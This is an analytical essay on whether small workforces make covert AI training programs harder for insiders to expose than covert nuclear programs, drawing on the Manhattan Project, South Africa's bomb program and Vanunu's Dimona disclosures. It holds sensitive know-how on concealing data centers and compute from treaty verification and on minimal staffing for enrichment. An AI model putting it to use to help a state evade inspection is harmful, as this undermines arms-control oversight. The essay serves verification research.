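# Workforce size and the risk of defection in secret AI and nuclear programs

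## The argument that fewer people make a secret safer

A covert program is a state project whose existence or purpose the state hides from other states and from treaty inspectors. Nuclear weapons programs are the usual examples. Workers have exposed several of them or confirmed what outsiders had only suspected, and the best known of these workers is the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu. Researchers who draft possible treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) now face the similar question of whether workers would expose a state that secretly trained a forbidden AI model.

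A secret AI program would probably need far fewer people than a secret nuclear program. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, including administrators, soldiers and construction workers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, estimate that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, based on developers' published contributor lists. If secrets get out through the people who know them, the AI program should be easier to hide.

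### What a state would be hiding

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, using many AI chips for weeks or months. The model starts as a large network of more or less random numbers, and the chips gradually adjust those numbers until the network predicts its training data well. Baker and colleagues call AI development "large-scale" when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. In early 2025, leading developers were already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips.

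No treaty limits AI training runs today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed one but conceded that the political will for it did not yet exist. Like several other proposals, it sets its limit in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four. The strictest bans runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Another sets the limit at 10^25, and the other two set it at 10^27.

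The number of people a violator needs depends on those exponents. Suppose each H100, the Nvidia chip usually used for comparison, sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40 percent of its rated peak. A small data center with 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 operations in roughly a month. Reaching 10^27 would take a very large industrial site with 100,000 of them more than nine months. Each would count as "a prohibited training run" under at least one draft.

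An agreement could also include rules, listed by Baker and colleagues, that require developers to test models for dangerous abilities or to halt work on a model that poses unmanageable risks. An essay in War on the Rocks takes as its test case a US–China agreement under which each side declares in advance any training run above a set size, so failing to declare one would be the violation. Some drafts restrict research as well as training, but research is harder to police because much of it needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers could have worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models on fewer than eight H100s.

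A state might cheat on an AI agreement for the same reason that states cheat on arms control, which is to gain an advantage over those that comply. Baker and colleagues observe that a state that limits its own AI while others continue puts itself at a strategic disadvantage. Scher therefore counts a secret state project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, among the main threats that verification has to address. How much such a project would gain depends on the agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a slowdown negotiated by the United States and China, under which declared projects continue. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. Under a complete halt, a covert program could gain an advantage just by continuing to make progress.

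### Four premises and a conclusion

In this argument, informed staff are those who know enough to reveal a program's purpose. Exposure is the point at which a rival state or an inspector has credible evidence of the program.

1. Each informed person adds some chance of exposure.
2. A nuclear weapons program needs thousands of people.
3. A prohibited training run needs a few hundred.
4. An AI worker is no more likely to expose the program than a nuclear worker.

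Therefore the staff of a covert AI program are less likely to expose it than the staff of a covert nuclear program.

Parts of this reasoning already appear in the verification literature. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people and so leave fewer traces. Baker and colleagues doubt that personnel-based checks would work against small-scale uses of AI, because so few people need to take part. For large-scale development, though, they think the workforce helps inspectors, since hundreds of people would have to collude without any of them disclosing the work. This is compatible with the conclusion above, because a program can be safer than the Manhattan Project and still not be safe.

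The premises as stated don't all count the same people. Premise 1 is about informed people, while premises 2 and 3 are about headcount, which includes everyone who works on a program whether or not they know its purpose. A bricklayer at a weapons plant is part of the headcount but may have nothing to reveal. States deliberately limit what workers know through compartmentalization, which means giving each worker only the information their task requires. If compartmentalization works better in a bomb factory than in an AI laboratory, the two programs will differ much less in informed staff than in headcount, and the nuclear program could in principle have fewer informed staff. For example, a program with 20,000 workers of whom 200 know its purpose has fewer informed staff than a program with 300 workers who all know.

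A leak also exposes a secret only if somebody receives the information, recognizes what it is and believes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* reports that American officials recorded more than 1,500 leaks from the wartime bomb project. Yet the project's internal historians still believed in 1944, wrongly, that it had escaped foreign espionage. The leaks that security officers counted were largely different from the disclosures that did the damage, so a count of leaks is a poor measure of how well a program has kept its secret from a rival.

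### Five ways in which insiders expose a program

An insider is anyone with authorized access to a program's sites, people or information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as human sources of evidence about secret AI work. Defectors can also provide such evidence.

A whistleblower deliberately reports wrongdoing to the public, an inspector or some other authority. Going public requires someone willing to publish the account and readers who find it credible, but no foreign contact or treaty. A defector leaves for another country and tells what he or she knows there. The defector has to get out first, and the program's managers learn from the person's absence that something has gone wrong.

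A recruited source stays at work and secretly passes information to a foreign intelligence service. *Espionage in Our AI Future*, a March 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, defines espionage this way, as the collection of secrets by intelligence officers from foreign agents. The article predicts that AI will make such sources more important, because it will flood other channels with noise and disinformation and may weaken the security of electronic communications. Recruitment is also the route the public hears about last, if at all, because a rival may have a source inside for years and prefer not to reveal it.

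The remaining routes require no disloyalty. One is careless talk, as when an engineer tells a friend why he has moved to a remote town, or complains about the chips in front of the wrong person. The other is an interview in which an inspector questions staff and one person's answer contradicts a colleague's. Baker and colleagues point out that interviewees could agree on a lie beforehand but might struggle to tell it convincingly. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for such interviews by giving inspectors the right to question facility personnel. However, the inspector must already know whom to ask.

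A small workforce reduces some of these risks more than others. A state that needs only 300 people can pick them for loyalty and watch them closely, which should reduce whistleblowing, defection and recruitment by foreign intelligence services by more than the smaller headcount alone would. This does less to prevent careless talk, and a loyal employee who lies badly can still give the secret away.

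### What evidence would weaken each premise

Each person who knows a secret adds some chance of exposure, but counting those people helps predict the overall risk only if their individual chances are similar enough. If most exposures in the nuclear record came from a few badly vetted or badly treated people, headcount would predict little, and a state with good personnel officers could run a large program with less risk of exposure than a careless state running a small one.

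*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the public would not know about nuclear weapons work that a state had kept secret well enough, so the record of known cases overstates how often such secrets come out. The paper also gives reasons to think that there are few hidden cases. A weapon meant to deter has to be known about, and of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. Undetected spies bias the record in the opposite direction, because a program that appears to have kept its secret may have had a foreign source in it. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, warns that the best human insiders may never be found and that organizations therefore underestimate how many they have.

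Evidence that a state could build a bomb with a few hundred people would count against premise 2, as would evidence that only a few hundred of the thousands involved knew what they were building. The Manhattan Project may be a poor guide to how many people a bomb requires, because it was the first nuclear weapons program and a wartime industrial effort. A later state that wants a handful of weapons would not need to repeat all of it.

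Premise 3 can be challenged from both sides. Contributor lists leave people out. Baker and colleagues mention the workers who build and maintain data centers and the staff of supplier companies. Large training runs still require so much hands-on maintenance that *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) treats it as the main obstacle to hiding a run on the seabed. Hiding a data center underground, or inside what looks like another kind of building, will probably also require more accomplices than building in the open. Baker and colleagues expect the same of distributed training, which splits a run over several sites linked by ordinary networks, when the network is extremely decentralized.

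However, a violator could restrict the work to a small group under surveillance, and AI systems are taking over some of the engineering. The size of the program is also uncertain. In an estimate quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before a deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. A few hundred people might comfortably run 1,000 chips, but it is much less clear that they could acquire, house and run 1.5 million.

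Premise 4 would be weaker if AI researchers were more willing than nuclear workers to defy an employer, had more friends abroad, or were more likely to believe that the project endangered everyone, including their own families. Proposed whistleblower programs, which would offer rewards and asylum, are meant to raise the odds of defection further. Selection could offset some of this risk. Scher expects criminal penalties and stigma to cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its level before an agreement, but calls the figure speculative. Those who kept working despite the law would presumably be the people least troubled by the ban, at least where they had a choice.

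The premises also omit how long the secret must be kept. A training run takes months and a weapons program usually takes years, which again favors the AI program. But the state has to collect its chips before the run starts, and afterwards it has to keep the model secret for as long as it wants to use it unobserved.

### Detection without insiders

Even when staff are unlikely to expose a secret program, the overall chance of exposure may not be low, because there are other ways to detect it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language account of verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that states checking an agreement would want to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Satellite images, electricity records and sales data can help locate the chips without an insider's help.

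These other methods find large data centers much more easily than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, because that much cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-meter container. One image classifier they cite recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in a small sample and missed every one below. These judgments assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go undetected.

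Electricity use has similar limits as evidence of a secret AI program. A steady 10-megawatt load shows up in a utility's records, but it could belong to a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts and note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a determined state might not need the grid. Chip purchases are easier to trace because only a few companies make the chips. Even so, the research group Epoch AI could link only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted worldwide to an owning company. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for after further work.

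These figures show that insiders would matter most under the lower of the proposed limits. A run that breaks a 10^27 limit within a year needs a site, or a set of sites, large enough for satellites and utilities to have a fair chance of detecting it. A run that breaks a 10^24 limit can take place on 1,000 chips in an unremarkable building. An inspector would have to rely much more on insiders to find it, and there would be fewer of them.

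## How many people a nuclear weapons program needs, and how many know its purpose

A nuclear weapons program has to build its plants, produce the explosive material, design and assemble the weapons, keep the work secret and administer it. In a large program, most of the staff work on construction and material production, and a worker can pour concrete or watch a gauge without knowing what the plant is for. Weapon design takes few people, but nearly all of them have to know the program's purpose. Some security and administrative staff also have to know it. For example, the officer who writes the security rules has to know what they protect, though a guard may know only which door to watch.

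The explosive material is either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of the much rarer uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing these materials, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of atomic spying.

Design can be much easier, depending on the type of bomb. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of uranium into another. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who inspected South Africa's program for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), considers such weapons fairly easy to design and simple to build (Kelley 2020, *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*). An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze its core, which takes more skill but less material.

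### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had 125,310 contractor employees at its peak in June 1944, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), which draws on a once-secret postwar report on the project's personnel. Most of them were building or running two huge sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium. Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most.

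Peak employment understates how many people worked on the Manhattan Project. Hanford's construction force lost about 20 percent of its workers in an average month and Oak Ridge's about 17 percent, mostly because people quit. Turnover was lower among Oak Ridge's plant operators, but still 6.6 percent a month. Wellerstein estimates that the project hired about 485,000 people up to August 1945, although this may count some rehired people twice. The total matters more for secrecy than the peak, because people who leave can still reveal what they know.

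According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Spotlight*, only project officials and top scientists understood what the Manhattan Project was trying to accomplish. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret. Plant work was easy to compartmentalize because an operator could keep a needle within a set range without knowing that the machine separated uranium. Distance also helped, since someone who understood one step at Oak Ridge had no reason to visit Los Alamos and see where the product went.

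The Manhattan Project's secrecy hid the purpose of the work much better than its existence. By the end of the war, 75,000 people lived in Oak Ridge and 50,000 at Hanford, in towns that, as Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* notes, did not appear on maps. Every resident knew that the government was doing something large and secret there. Even workers who didn't know the purpose were therefore a risk, because they could have revealed the site to a foreign intelligence service, which would then have had good reason to investigate.

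### Loose talk and Soviet spies

Most of the Manhattan Project's more than 1,500 recorded leaks seem to have been careless talk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. The article draws on the *Manhattan District History*, the project's official internal account. Counterintelligence agents also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand, a reminder of the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again.

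Some of the leaks started outside the workforce. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, which they contrasted with the infinitely greater power of God. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided that it was harmless. The total number of leaks therefore depends heavily on how diligently agents followed up what they heard.

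The disclosures that reached a rival came from a handful of people. Klaus Fuchs, a theoretical physicist and Communist refugee from Germany, had offered information to Soviet intelligence while doing nuclear research in Britain, and continued after Britain sent him to the American project. Ted Hall, another physicist, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied part of a plutonium bomb's triggering mechanism. Fuchs and Hall acted mainly out of political conviction, and Hall said he did not want the Soviet Union to face blackmail at a peace conference.

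Soviet spies in the project passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Moscow received the implosion design from two separate sources, so Soviet officials were confident that the FBI had not planted it. British and American investigators did not identify Fuchs until 1949, when they decrypted Soviet cables. Although the Soviet Union had known about the bomb during the war, the American public did not learn of it until August 6, 1945, when President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the astonishment at a secret operation comparable in size to the car industry.

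Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all worked at Los Alamos, which had less than 2 percent of the contractor workforce at the peak. This is what one would expect if the risk of defection depends on the number of informed staff rather than on total headcount. But Russell McNutt gave the Soviets plant designs from Oak Ridge, and Alan Nunn May gave them reactor data from Canada. The risk also depends on who the informed people are. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that a wartime project that needed the best available physicists could not be choosy about them.

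The size of the workforce did become a worry after Hiroshima, when the project's purpose became public and every plant worker could understand his or her piece of the story. Within days the government published the Smyth Report, a technical account of how the bomb was developed, partly to set clear limits on what former employees could discuss. Officials expected trouble from journalists and from the tens of thousands of people who had left the project.

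### South Africa's smaller program

South Africa built six nuclear devices and most of a seventh with about 400 people working on the program at any one time and about 1,000 over its whole life. A state can therefore build a small arsenal with far fewer people than the Manhattan Project employed, even if the true South African figures were twice as high.

David Albright's 1994 account for the Institute for Science and International Security gives staff numbers for South Africa's nuclear weapons work. The civilian Atomic Energy Board began the work, and its chairman later recalled that only three engineers did the early research on ballistics and implosion. Armscor, the state arms company, took over production in 1979. In the early 1980s its nuclear program employed about 100 people, of whom about 40 worked directly on weapons and 20 built the devices. By 1989 the program had 300 staff, about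 half of whom worked directly on weapons.

These figures leave out much of the work behind the bombs. If Armscor had 300 people in 1989, a total of 400 leaves only about 100 for everything else, including uranium production. I doubt that covers everyone at the Y-Plant, the enrichment plant near Pretoria, and it can't include the uranium miners or the people who built the plant. The plant also had civilian uses. Waldo Stumpf, who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, notes that it supplied fuel for a research reactor and served as a test bed for a larger commercial plant. Many of its workers could reasonably have thought of themselves as civilian nuclear staff.

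South Africa's enrichment program is the best evidence that headcount matters to secrecy. The program began in a small warehouse in central Pretoria in the 1960s, and the government kept its existence secret at first. As more organizations and individuals learned of it, the government concluded that it could not keep the secret. In 1970 it announced the plant and said that the purpose was commercial. This plausible cover story protected the more important secret, which was the plant's real purpose.

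Armscor's own site, a two-floor building called Circle, had no such public explanation. It stood deep inside a vehicle-testing ground, behind a sign that said "Workshop", and only project participants could enter. Armscor limited top secret clearance to people born in South Africa who held no other citizenship. It sent uranium out at night and, during dismantlement, posted military guards along the road. It withdrew the guards after they attracted attention and a local resident demanded to know what was happening.

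Sources disagree on how many of the 1,000 knew what they were working on. Stumpf, quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy*, said fewer than five or ten people had an overview of the program. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* also limits knowledge of the program to a handful of ministers and the officials directly involved. But the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*, published when the news broke, counts the project's workers among those who knew.

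These accounts are compatible, because a person can expose a program without having an overview of it. A technician who machines uranium into the projectile for a gun barrel knows that he is helping to build a bomb, even if he doesn't know how many there are or where the uranium comes from. The five or ten people who had an overview, by Stumpf's count, were therefore a small part of the staff who knew the program's purpose. That group must have included at least the 40 direct weapons workers of the early 1980s and the roughly 150 of 1989. Circle's secretaries and guards could probably guess the purpose.

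### What outsiders knew before 1993

President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament about the bombs on March 24, 1993, after the state had dismantled them. Tielman de Waal, the head of Armscor, found it amazing that more than 1,000 people had worked on the project and "not a single one said a word". If he was right, South Africa's program would be strong evidence against premise 1, that each informed person adds some chance of exposure.

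But South Africa's program was an open secret for much of its existence. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite detected preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, an American satellite confirmed the finding, and by the end of the month the *Washington Post* had quoted an American official who was 99 percent certain that the site was being prepared for a nuclear test. South Africa shut the site down under diplomatic pressure. Dan Smith, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes in his preface to Kelley's study that in the 1980s most analysts, inside and outside governments, assumed the weapons program existed.

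Foreign governments lacked details about the program. Declassified documents collected in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (Richelson 2006) show that the United States did not know how far it had progressed. In 1984 CIA analysts believed that South Africa had already stockpiled the components for several devices, and they thought it reasonable to assume that research was continuing. They apparently did not know about a safety defect, discovered around 1982, that kept Armscor from completing any device until it had redesigned the mechanism. Kelley regards this defect as the central event of those years, and a single engineer could have revealed it to the CIA.

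De Waal could vouch only for the disclosures he had heard about, and somebody may have talked without his knowing. A CIA report of March 1983 drew on new information that confirmed and expanded what the agency knew, and Richelson thinks this information almost certainly came from a human source. It was mostly historical, and the agency still had no direct intelligence on developments after the Kalahari episode. The source may have been a former insider or somebody who had heard the story from one.

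Other South African cases are weaker evidence than they appear. The academic Renfrew Christie went to prison in 1980 for passing details of the country's nuclear power program to the African National Congress (ANC), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Program*, but the power program is not the weapons program. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval commander who spied for the Soviet Union, told Albright that Soviet officials had presented evidence of the weapons program to the Americans in 1976. Gerhardt had heard this from a Russian, and his account doesn't establish that he was the source of the evidence.

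No worker forced the final announcement either. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and had to declare its uranium, and IAEA inspectors became suspicious when they saw how much of it was weapon-grade metal. Western intelligence had also told them about Building 5000, where scientists had once tested a bomb's uranium core. Details of the inspections leaked to the press, and the ANC pushed the government to explain. De Klerk acknowledged in the announcement that the accusations had begun to resemble a campaign.

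South Africa's experience suggests that a few hundred people can keep the details of a nuclear weapons program from the public for well over a decade. They can still fail to hide the program's existence, because people with no contact with the staff can see a test shaft in the desert and an enrichment plant outside the capital.

### Could a few dozen people do it?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that enrichment no longer needs a large workforce. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of the gas centrifuge in twenty countries. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, and a plant repeats this through many machines until enough uranium-235 has accumulated. Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help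 or materials that export controls could block.

According to a passage from Kemp's article, reproduced in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit into a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. The claim has historical support, since Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources", as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports.

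If Kemp is right, premise 2 can no longer rely on enrichment, which accounted for most of the Manhattan Project's effort. But his claim is only about an enrichment plant. A program also has to obtain the uranium, convert it into the gas that centrifuges need, turn the enriched product back into metal and make a weapon out of it. Once it has working centrifuges, it still has to run enough of them for long enough to produce material for a bomb. South Africa used a different enrichment process, but its staff needed years of trial and error before they produced significant amounts of enriched uranium.

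The amount of uranium a bomb needs also depends on its design. Each South African gun-type device used about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and Albright reports a preliminary estimate that the uranium in all seven would have been enough for 14 implosion weapons. A state that chooses the gun design because it requires fewer designers therefore needs about twice as much enrichment per weapon. If its plant were sized for one implosion bomb a year, it would have to wait two years for each gun-type weapon or build and staff a second plant.

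The classic evidence on how many people it takes to design a nuclear weapon is the Nth Country Experiment, which the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began in 1964. The laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified literature. They rejected a gun-type design as too easy and chose an implosion design instead. After about three years, the laboratory's experts judged their design credible. So two or three capable people could do the theoretical work, which is consistent with South Africa's program starting with three engineers.

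The physicists did not have to build the weapon they designed, though. They had no uranium or plutonium to cast and no explosives to machine, and when they proposed a test, weapons experts told them how it would have turned out. In South Africa, getting from a design to a usable weapon took years. The Atomic Energy Board had a device ready, except for its uranium, in 1977. Armscor completed the first one that met its own safety and reliability standards in August 1987, and its staff had grown past 100 by the end of the decade. A state willing to accept a crude device could skip much of this work, but probably not all of it.

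Kemp's few dozen people and Armscor's original 100 add up to perhaps 150. With staff for uranium conversion and procurement, and more guards, a minimal program might need 200 to 500 people. This is a guess that combines parts of different programs, and no state is publicly known to have made a bomb this way. Still, the estimate is low enough to cast doubt on the idea that a program technically requires thousands of people.

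A small centrifuge program hidden in a warehouse would also lose some of the protection that earlier programs got from compartmentalization. Workers at a declared plant can believe they are making reactor fuel, which is what the South African government publicly said its plant was for. Workers at a hidden plant would wonder why reactor fuel had to be made in secret. As the headcount falls, the share of workers who know or guess the purpose therefore probably rises, so the number of informed staff falls much less than the headcount does. Detection would also depend more on insiders, because outsiders can see little of a small plant. *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, LobeLog's review of Kemp's article, calls the risk of remote detection small.

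### Headcount and informed staff compared

Nobody has published a list of who knew the purpose of the Manhattan Project. An estimate can start with up to 2,000 people at Los Alamos, though some were clerks and laborers who may not have known. Scientists and officials elsewhere also knew. A range of 1,000 to 5,000 people at any one time seems reasonable, or about 1 to 4 percent of the peak workforce. For South Africa in the late 1980s, the range is 150 to 400. The lower bound includes only Armscor's direct weapons staff, and the upper bound assumes that everyone in the official count knew.

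By these estimates, the Manhattan Project had about 300 times as many workers as South Africa's program but perhaps only 3 to 30 times as many informed staff. Premise 2 holds for the first bomb program, but for a later state that wants a few weapons, it is probably wrong about informed staff and may be wrong about headcount.

In the table, "documented" means a figure comes from program records, or from accounts based on those records or on officials' statements. "Estimated" means someone calculated or inferred it.

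| Program | Headcount | Informed staff at one time | Years of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 contractor employees at peak (documented); about 485,000 hired by August 1945 (estimated) | 1,000 to 5,000 (estimated) | About 3, from late 1942 to August 1945 (documented) |
| South Africa, whole program | About 400 at one time and 1,000 in all (documented, but probably omits some enrichment staff) | 150 to 400 in the late 1980s (estimated) | About 19, from approval in 1974 to March 1993 (documented, though accounts differ on the start) |
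| South Africa, Armscor's part only | About 100 in the early 1980s, 300 by 1989 (documented) | 40 to 100, rising to 150 to 300 (estimated) | About 14, from 1979 to March 1993 (documented) |
| Minimal centrifuge program, hypothetical | 200 to 500 (estimated) | Most of the headcount (estimated) | Unknown |

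## What nuclear insiders revealed: Vanunu and other cases

Informed staff endanger a program's secrecy only if some of them talk, as Mordechai Vanunu did. He was a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona from November 1976 until October 1985. About 2,700 people worked there, but only 150 worked in Machon 2, the underground plant where Vanunu spent much of his time. These figures rest on one journalist's reporting, in Seymour Hersh's book *The Samson Option*, which Exploring Real History (2018) reproduces.

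Staff in Machon 2 dissolved spent reactor fuel and separated the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor* (Glaser and Miller, 2011) summarizes Vanunu's account, in which the plant had six floors below ground and its staff also made weapon components there. Most of the 150 staff could therefore probably tell what the work was for. They made up less than 6 percent of the center's workforce, although some of the people who ran the reactor next door must have had a good idea of its purpose too.

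Dimona's security officers had plenty of warning about Vanunu. While working there, he studied at Ben-Gurion University in Beersheba, campaigned for equal rights for Arab citizens and, in March 1984, founded a left-wing group with five Arab and four Jewish students. His security file recorded "left-wing and pro-Arab beliefs". Officers questioned him that May and warned him not to disclose anything, then questioned him again in June and after a student trip to Paris. He still had access to the plant in September 1985, when he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs on two consecutive nights, according to *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021). Some showed a control room and mock-up bomb components.

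Accounts of Vanunu's departure differ. The Sunday Times' front-page story *Revealed* (1986) says that Dimona laid him off in November 1985 along with 180 other workers. In another account, his union had already reversed a layoff earlier that year, and he resigned in October because his superiors kept trying to move him to less sensitive work. If the second account is right, these attempts to move him, his superiors' main precaution, failed to prevent the photographs and helped push him out. He left with severance pay and a reference letter praising his work.

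Before going to a newspaper, Vanunu left Israel in January 1986, traveled through Asia and settled in Sydney, where he drove a taxi and joined an Anglican church. In Sydney he met Oscar Guerrero, a Colombian freelance journalist, who told him his story could be worth up to $1 million. Vanunu's motives were probably mixed. He opposed nuclear weapons, and he felt the people who ran Dimona looked down on him as a Moroccan Jew. He also expected some money, which he later said he had meant to share with the church.

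### How the Sunday Times checked his account

Guerrero failed to interest *Newsweek*, but the *Sunday Times* of London sent a reporter, Peter Hounam, to Australia. Hounam recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu* that a mistake would have had severe consequences for him and for the paper, which had already embarrassed itself in 1983 by promoting forged diaries of Adolf Hitler.

The paper checked Vanunu's identity separately from his technical claims. One of its reporters went to Israel and found neighbors and university acquaintances who knew him or could confirm that he had worked at Dimona. The paper's staff questioned Vanunu for four weeks and had Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, interview him to look for scientific flaws. Barnaby found that Vanunu knew the processes in detail and could quote exact flow rates. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb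 designer, studied the photographs and a transcript and was convinced. Other scientists in Britain's nuclear industry agreed but asked to remain anonymous.

Israeli officials knew about the story well before it appeared. According to the journalist Louis Toscano, Guerrero had gone to an Israeli consulate in August and offered to help find a traitor in exchange for money. In September the *Sunday Times* showed the Israeli embassy some of the photographs to give it a chance to respond. On September 30 a woman posing as an American tourist persuaded Vanunu to fly with her to Rome. She was an agent of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and her colleagues drugged him there and put him on a ship to Israel.

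Vanunu was already a prisoner when the story appeared on October 5, 1986. An Israeli court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel still forbids him to leave the country.

The abduction silenced Vanunu but made his account more believable. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, an analysis of the affair, interprets Israel's prompt action as a sign that the government took his story seriously. Israel's official position did not change. Two days after the story was published, JTA's *Peres* (1986) reported that Prime Minister Shimon Peres had told his cabinet that Israel would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region.

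### A truthful witness and an inflated estimate

The experts the *Sunday Times* consulted calculated that Israel had built between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times the previous estimate. They assumed Dimona produced 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. Taylor said the program was considerably more advanced than any earlier report or conjecture he knew of had suggested.

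Later researchers accepted Vanunu's testimony but lowered the estimate of annual plutonium production. His figures give two different totals. He said that workers made nine 130-gram plutonium "buttons" a week for about eight months of the year, which comes to 40 kilograms. He also said that a solution containing up to 0.175 grams of plutonium per liter flowed through one unit at a standard rate of 20.9 liters an hour, which comes to 21 kilograms over 242 days of continuous operation.

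Glaser and Miller accepted the higher output in 2011, partly because Vanunu had also mentioned faster flow rates. Ten years later, Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin simulated the reactor and found about 20 kilograms a year more plausible. A higher figure would have required more uranium and more power than the reactor could practically handle. They suggest that the buttons included plutonium from older weapons, which Israel was recycling into new designs without Vanunu's knowledge.

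By their figures, Israel had produced about 390 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1986, enough for roughly 80 to 100 weapons at 4 to 5 kilograms each. The low end of the *Sunday Times* range was therefore about right, and the high end was about double what it should have been. Even an honest insider's account can mislead people who use it to estimate the size of a program. Vanunu seems to have reported accurately what he saw, but he worked in one part of a compartmentalized plant and could not tell where all the plutonium on his line had come from.

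### What Washington already knew

The United States knew about Dimona and its military purpose before Vanunu's disclosures. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the discovery to the summer of 1960, when an Israeli oil executive mentioned the project to an American businessman, who told diplomats at the embassy in Tel Aviv. In September the American ambassador saw the construction site from a helicopter and asked what it was. Addy Cohen, the Israeli official accompanying him, improvised and said it was a textile plant. Henry Gomberg, a visiting professor of nuclear engineering from Michigan, then learned that the project involved experiments with plutonium.

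On December 8, 1960, American intelligence agencies formally concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site. Israel had kept its main secret for about five years after deciding to start the program, and careless talk did much to expose it. Cohen and Burr call the late discovery a major intelligence failure, because American pressure on the foreign suppliers, France and Norway, a year or two earlier might have stopped the project.

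Despite their suspicions, American officials lacked proof and did not have detailed knowledge of the secret agreement with France, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*. One American report from December 1960 correctly stated that Dimona would have a reprocessing plant. But Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found that all known later reports treated the question as unsettled until the late 1960s.

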